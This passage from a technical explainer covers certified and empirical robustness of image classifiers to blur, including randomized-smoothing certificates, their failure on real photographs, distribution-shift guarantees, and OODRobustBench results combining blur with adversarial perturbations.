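| Glass | 46.6 | 72.2 | 8.0 | 14.0 | 13.8 |
| Motion | 54.8 | 70.2 | 14.2 | 25.2 | 11.4 |
| Zoom | 52.6 | 75.2 | 21.4 | 31.0 | 20.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the benefit extends to all the blurs. On ImageNet, it shrinks from 22 points on Gaussian blur to 12 on defocus and 6 on glass blur, and disappears on motion and zoom blur. This resembles the earlier result for VGG-16, where training on disk-shaped blur slightly lowered accuracy on horizontal motion blur.

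AugMix does better than TSS on motion and zoom blur, yet its certified accuracy against the combined transformations is zero on ImageNet. A certified accuracy of zero means only that the certification method could not prove anything about the network's answers, which may still be correct on some blurred images.

#### Where real photographs break the assumptions

The proof requires the attacker's blur and the classifier's random blur to combine into a single blur of the same kind. Gaussian blurs do this, but most other kernels don't, and a real lens rarely has a Gaussian kernel. For example, blurring with one disk and then another does not give a larger disk, even though the variances add, as they do for any two kernels.

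Clipping violates the assumption in a different way, because a lens blurs light before the sensor cuts off values above white. Suppose a lamp covers one pixel against a black background and is ten times brighter than white. A lens that spreads the lamp's light evenly over nine pixels makes each one slightly brighter than white, so the photograph shows a white patch. If software instead blurs a sharp photograph, in which the lamp has already been cut to 255, the value for white, each of the nine pixels gets only about 28.

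Rounding matters most for heavy blur because it can erase patterns that the blur has made very faint, as in the earlier worked example. On a CIFAR-10 image, a blur of σ = 4 can make even stripes that repeat only four times across the picture faint enough for rounding to erase. A network that receives unrounded values could still use these faint patterns. If the experiments kept unrounded values, some of the certified accuracy may depend on detail too faint to survive in an ordinary image file.

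The proof does not cover the sensor noise in real photographs, which arises after the lens has blurred the scene, or the light that can spill into the picture from just outside the frame. It also gives no guarantee for sharpened images, because it deals only with added variance.

Even with perfect Gaussian blur, someone who receives a blurred photograph doesn't have the sharp original. Certifying the blurred photograph shows that more blur would not change the answer, but not that the sharp original would have received the same answer. Certified accuracy on a sharp test set is therefore more useful for estimating how often a system will cope with blur than for checking one blurred photograph.

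### Guarantees for a whole set of images

The certificate above limits the blur on each image separately. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, instead limit the average change over a distribution, so some images may change much more than others. They prove that

|accuracy before the shift − accuracy after it| ≤ ψ(ε).

Here ε is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change per image that turns one distribution into the other. The classifier transforms each image at random before labelling it, and ψ limits how much those random transformations can differ when the original image changes.

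Their experiments on natural shifts covered colour, hue, and brightness with saturation, but not blur. The theorem requires two successive transformations to combine by adding their parameters, which Gaussian blur does if the parameter is variance. For added blur and exponentially distributed random variance, the same argument gives

ψ(ε) = 1 − exp(−λε),

which is exactly the share of votes that an added variance of ε would delete.

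With a mean random variance of 4, an average added variance of 1 can lower accuracy by at most 22 percentage points. If the randomised classifier scores 80% on sharp images, it is therefore guaranteed to score at least 58% on the blurred ones. When the average added variance is 4, the guaranteed minimum falls to 17%.

This guarantee is much weaker than the certificate for individual images because ψ does not depend on how one-sided the original vote was. For one image with pA = 0.9 and added variance of 4, the earlier calculation guarantees the winner 73% of the votes, while this one guarantees 27%.

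With the weaker guarantee, though, the classifier needs only one random copy of each image, and Kumar and colleagues estimate that certifying a whole distribution takes about as many samples as the usual methods need for one image. The guarantee would suit a hospital that knows roughly how much its scanner blurs slides on average but not which slides are worst affected. The hospital would still need a reliable estimate of that average, and the scanner's blur would need to be close to Gaussian.

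### Attacking images that are already blurred

A network can withstand blur and adversarial perturbations separately but fail when they occur together. Suppose a linear classifier correctly labels an image that is 0.5 from the decision boundary. Blur moves the image 0.3 closer, leaving a distance of 0.2. A perturbation of length 0.25 can now change the label, though neither the blur nor the perturbation could change it alone.

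*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 networks, most of them adversarially trained, on images that were both shifted and attacked. The shifted images came from the 15 common corruptions at five severities and from four other test sets for each dataset, such as pictures in different visual styles. The attacks used the kind of perturbation each network had been trained against. "Robustness" below means accuracy on attacked images.

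Robustness fell on shifted images by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, 20 points for those trained against ℓ2 perturbations, and 27 points for ImageNet networks. These averages are weak evidence about blur, because corruptions count for only half of each average and the four blurs together for 13%, and because the losses varied widely between corruptions. In the CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, robustness fell by 30 points under fog and 32 under low contrast, but only by 8 to 12 under the three kinds of noise.

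#### Predicting robustness on blurred images

Networks that are more robust on ordinary images are usually more robust on shifted ones too. For the CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, the fitted line over all corruptions is

robustness on corrupted images = 0.79 · robustness on ordinary images − 4.2,

with both values in per cent. A network with 60% robustness on ordinary images should therefore have about 43% on corrupted ones.

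The table shows how well such lines fit for each blur. R² is the share of the variation between networks that the line explains, and 1 is a perfect fit. The first two columns relate accuracy on ordinary images to accuracy on blurred ones, with no attack. The last column relates adversarial robustness on the two kinds of images.

| Blur | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Robustness, adversarial training |
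|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Glass | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Motion | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Zoom | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

A developer choosing among adversarially trained networks can therefore learn a lot about their robustness on blurred images by testing them on sharp ones. Among ordinary networks, accuracy on sharp images is a much weaker predictor of accuracy under glass blur.

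Even when the fit is good, blur can reduce robustness by a large but predictable amount. The fit also depends on including a wide range of networks, from weak to strong. Li, Wang and colleagues found that leaving out the weaker networks further weakened the relationship for shifts where it was already weaker, such as noise, fog and contrast. A line fitted to all the networks may be little help in choosing between the best two.

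They also use such lines to predict how far current training methods can go. On ImageNet, they estimate that robustness averaged over all the shifted images cannot exceed 43%. The CIFAR-10 line above gives only 75% on corrupted images for a network with perfect robustness on ordinary ones. But the most robust CIFAR-10 network they list scored 71% on ordinary images, so this prediction assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the data. A new training method could break the pattern, and they recommend looking for one.

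#### Accuracy on corrupted images is a different skill

The networks that classify shifted images most accurately have almost no robustness to attack. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of four CIFAR-10 networks from OODRobustBench. The first two are adversarially trained, and the last two were built to handle common corruptions, including one by Kireev and colleagues.

| Network | Ordinary images | Shifted images | Ordinary, attacked | Shifted, attacked |
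|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most robust on ordinary images | 93.3 | 76.0 | 70.8 | 44.5 |
| Older adversarially trained network | 83.3 | 65.0 | 43.3 | 25.4 |
| Built for corruptions | 96.6 | 83.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Built for corruptions, Kireev and colleagues | 94.8 | 80.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The third network is the better choice if the only concern is a badly focused lens. If deliberate attacks are also likely, the first is better, because it still labels 44.5% of shifted images correctly under attack, though it scores about 7 points lower than the third on shifted images without an attack. These figures average over all the shifts, so the ranking could differ on blurred images alone. All the networks date from 2023 or earlier, and CIFAR-10 images are tiny.

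Results from other kinds of shift suggest that robustness can fall much further. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues, in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, trained networks on several image collections and attacked them on one left out of training. On a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, robustness fell from 76% on the training collections to 57% on the new one. On photographs of wild animals from different locations, it fell from 53% to 4%. Even without an attack, the same networks scored only 28% at the new locations, so part of that drop came from a failure of ordinary generalisation.

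Alhamoud and colleagues also tested certificates against small perturbations and against changes such as rotation and shifting, and found that these partly carried over to unseen collections. Visual similarity between the training and test collections poorly predicted how well they carried over. Photographs were the least similar to the other three styles by their measure, yet certified accuracy carried over best to them. None of these tests used blur, but the results are a reason not to assume that a network keeps most of its robustness on a slightly blurred image just because the image looks almost the same.
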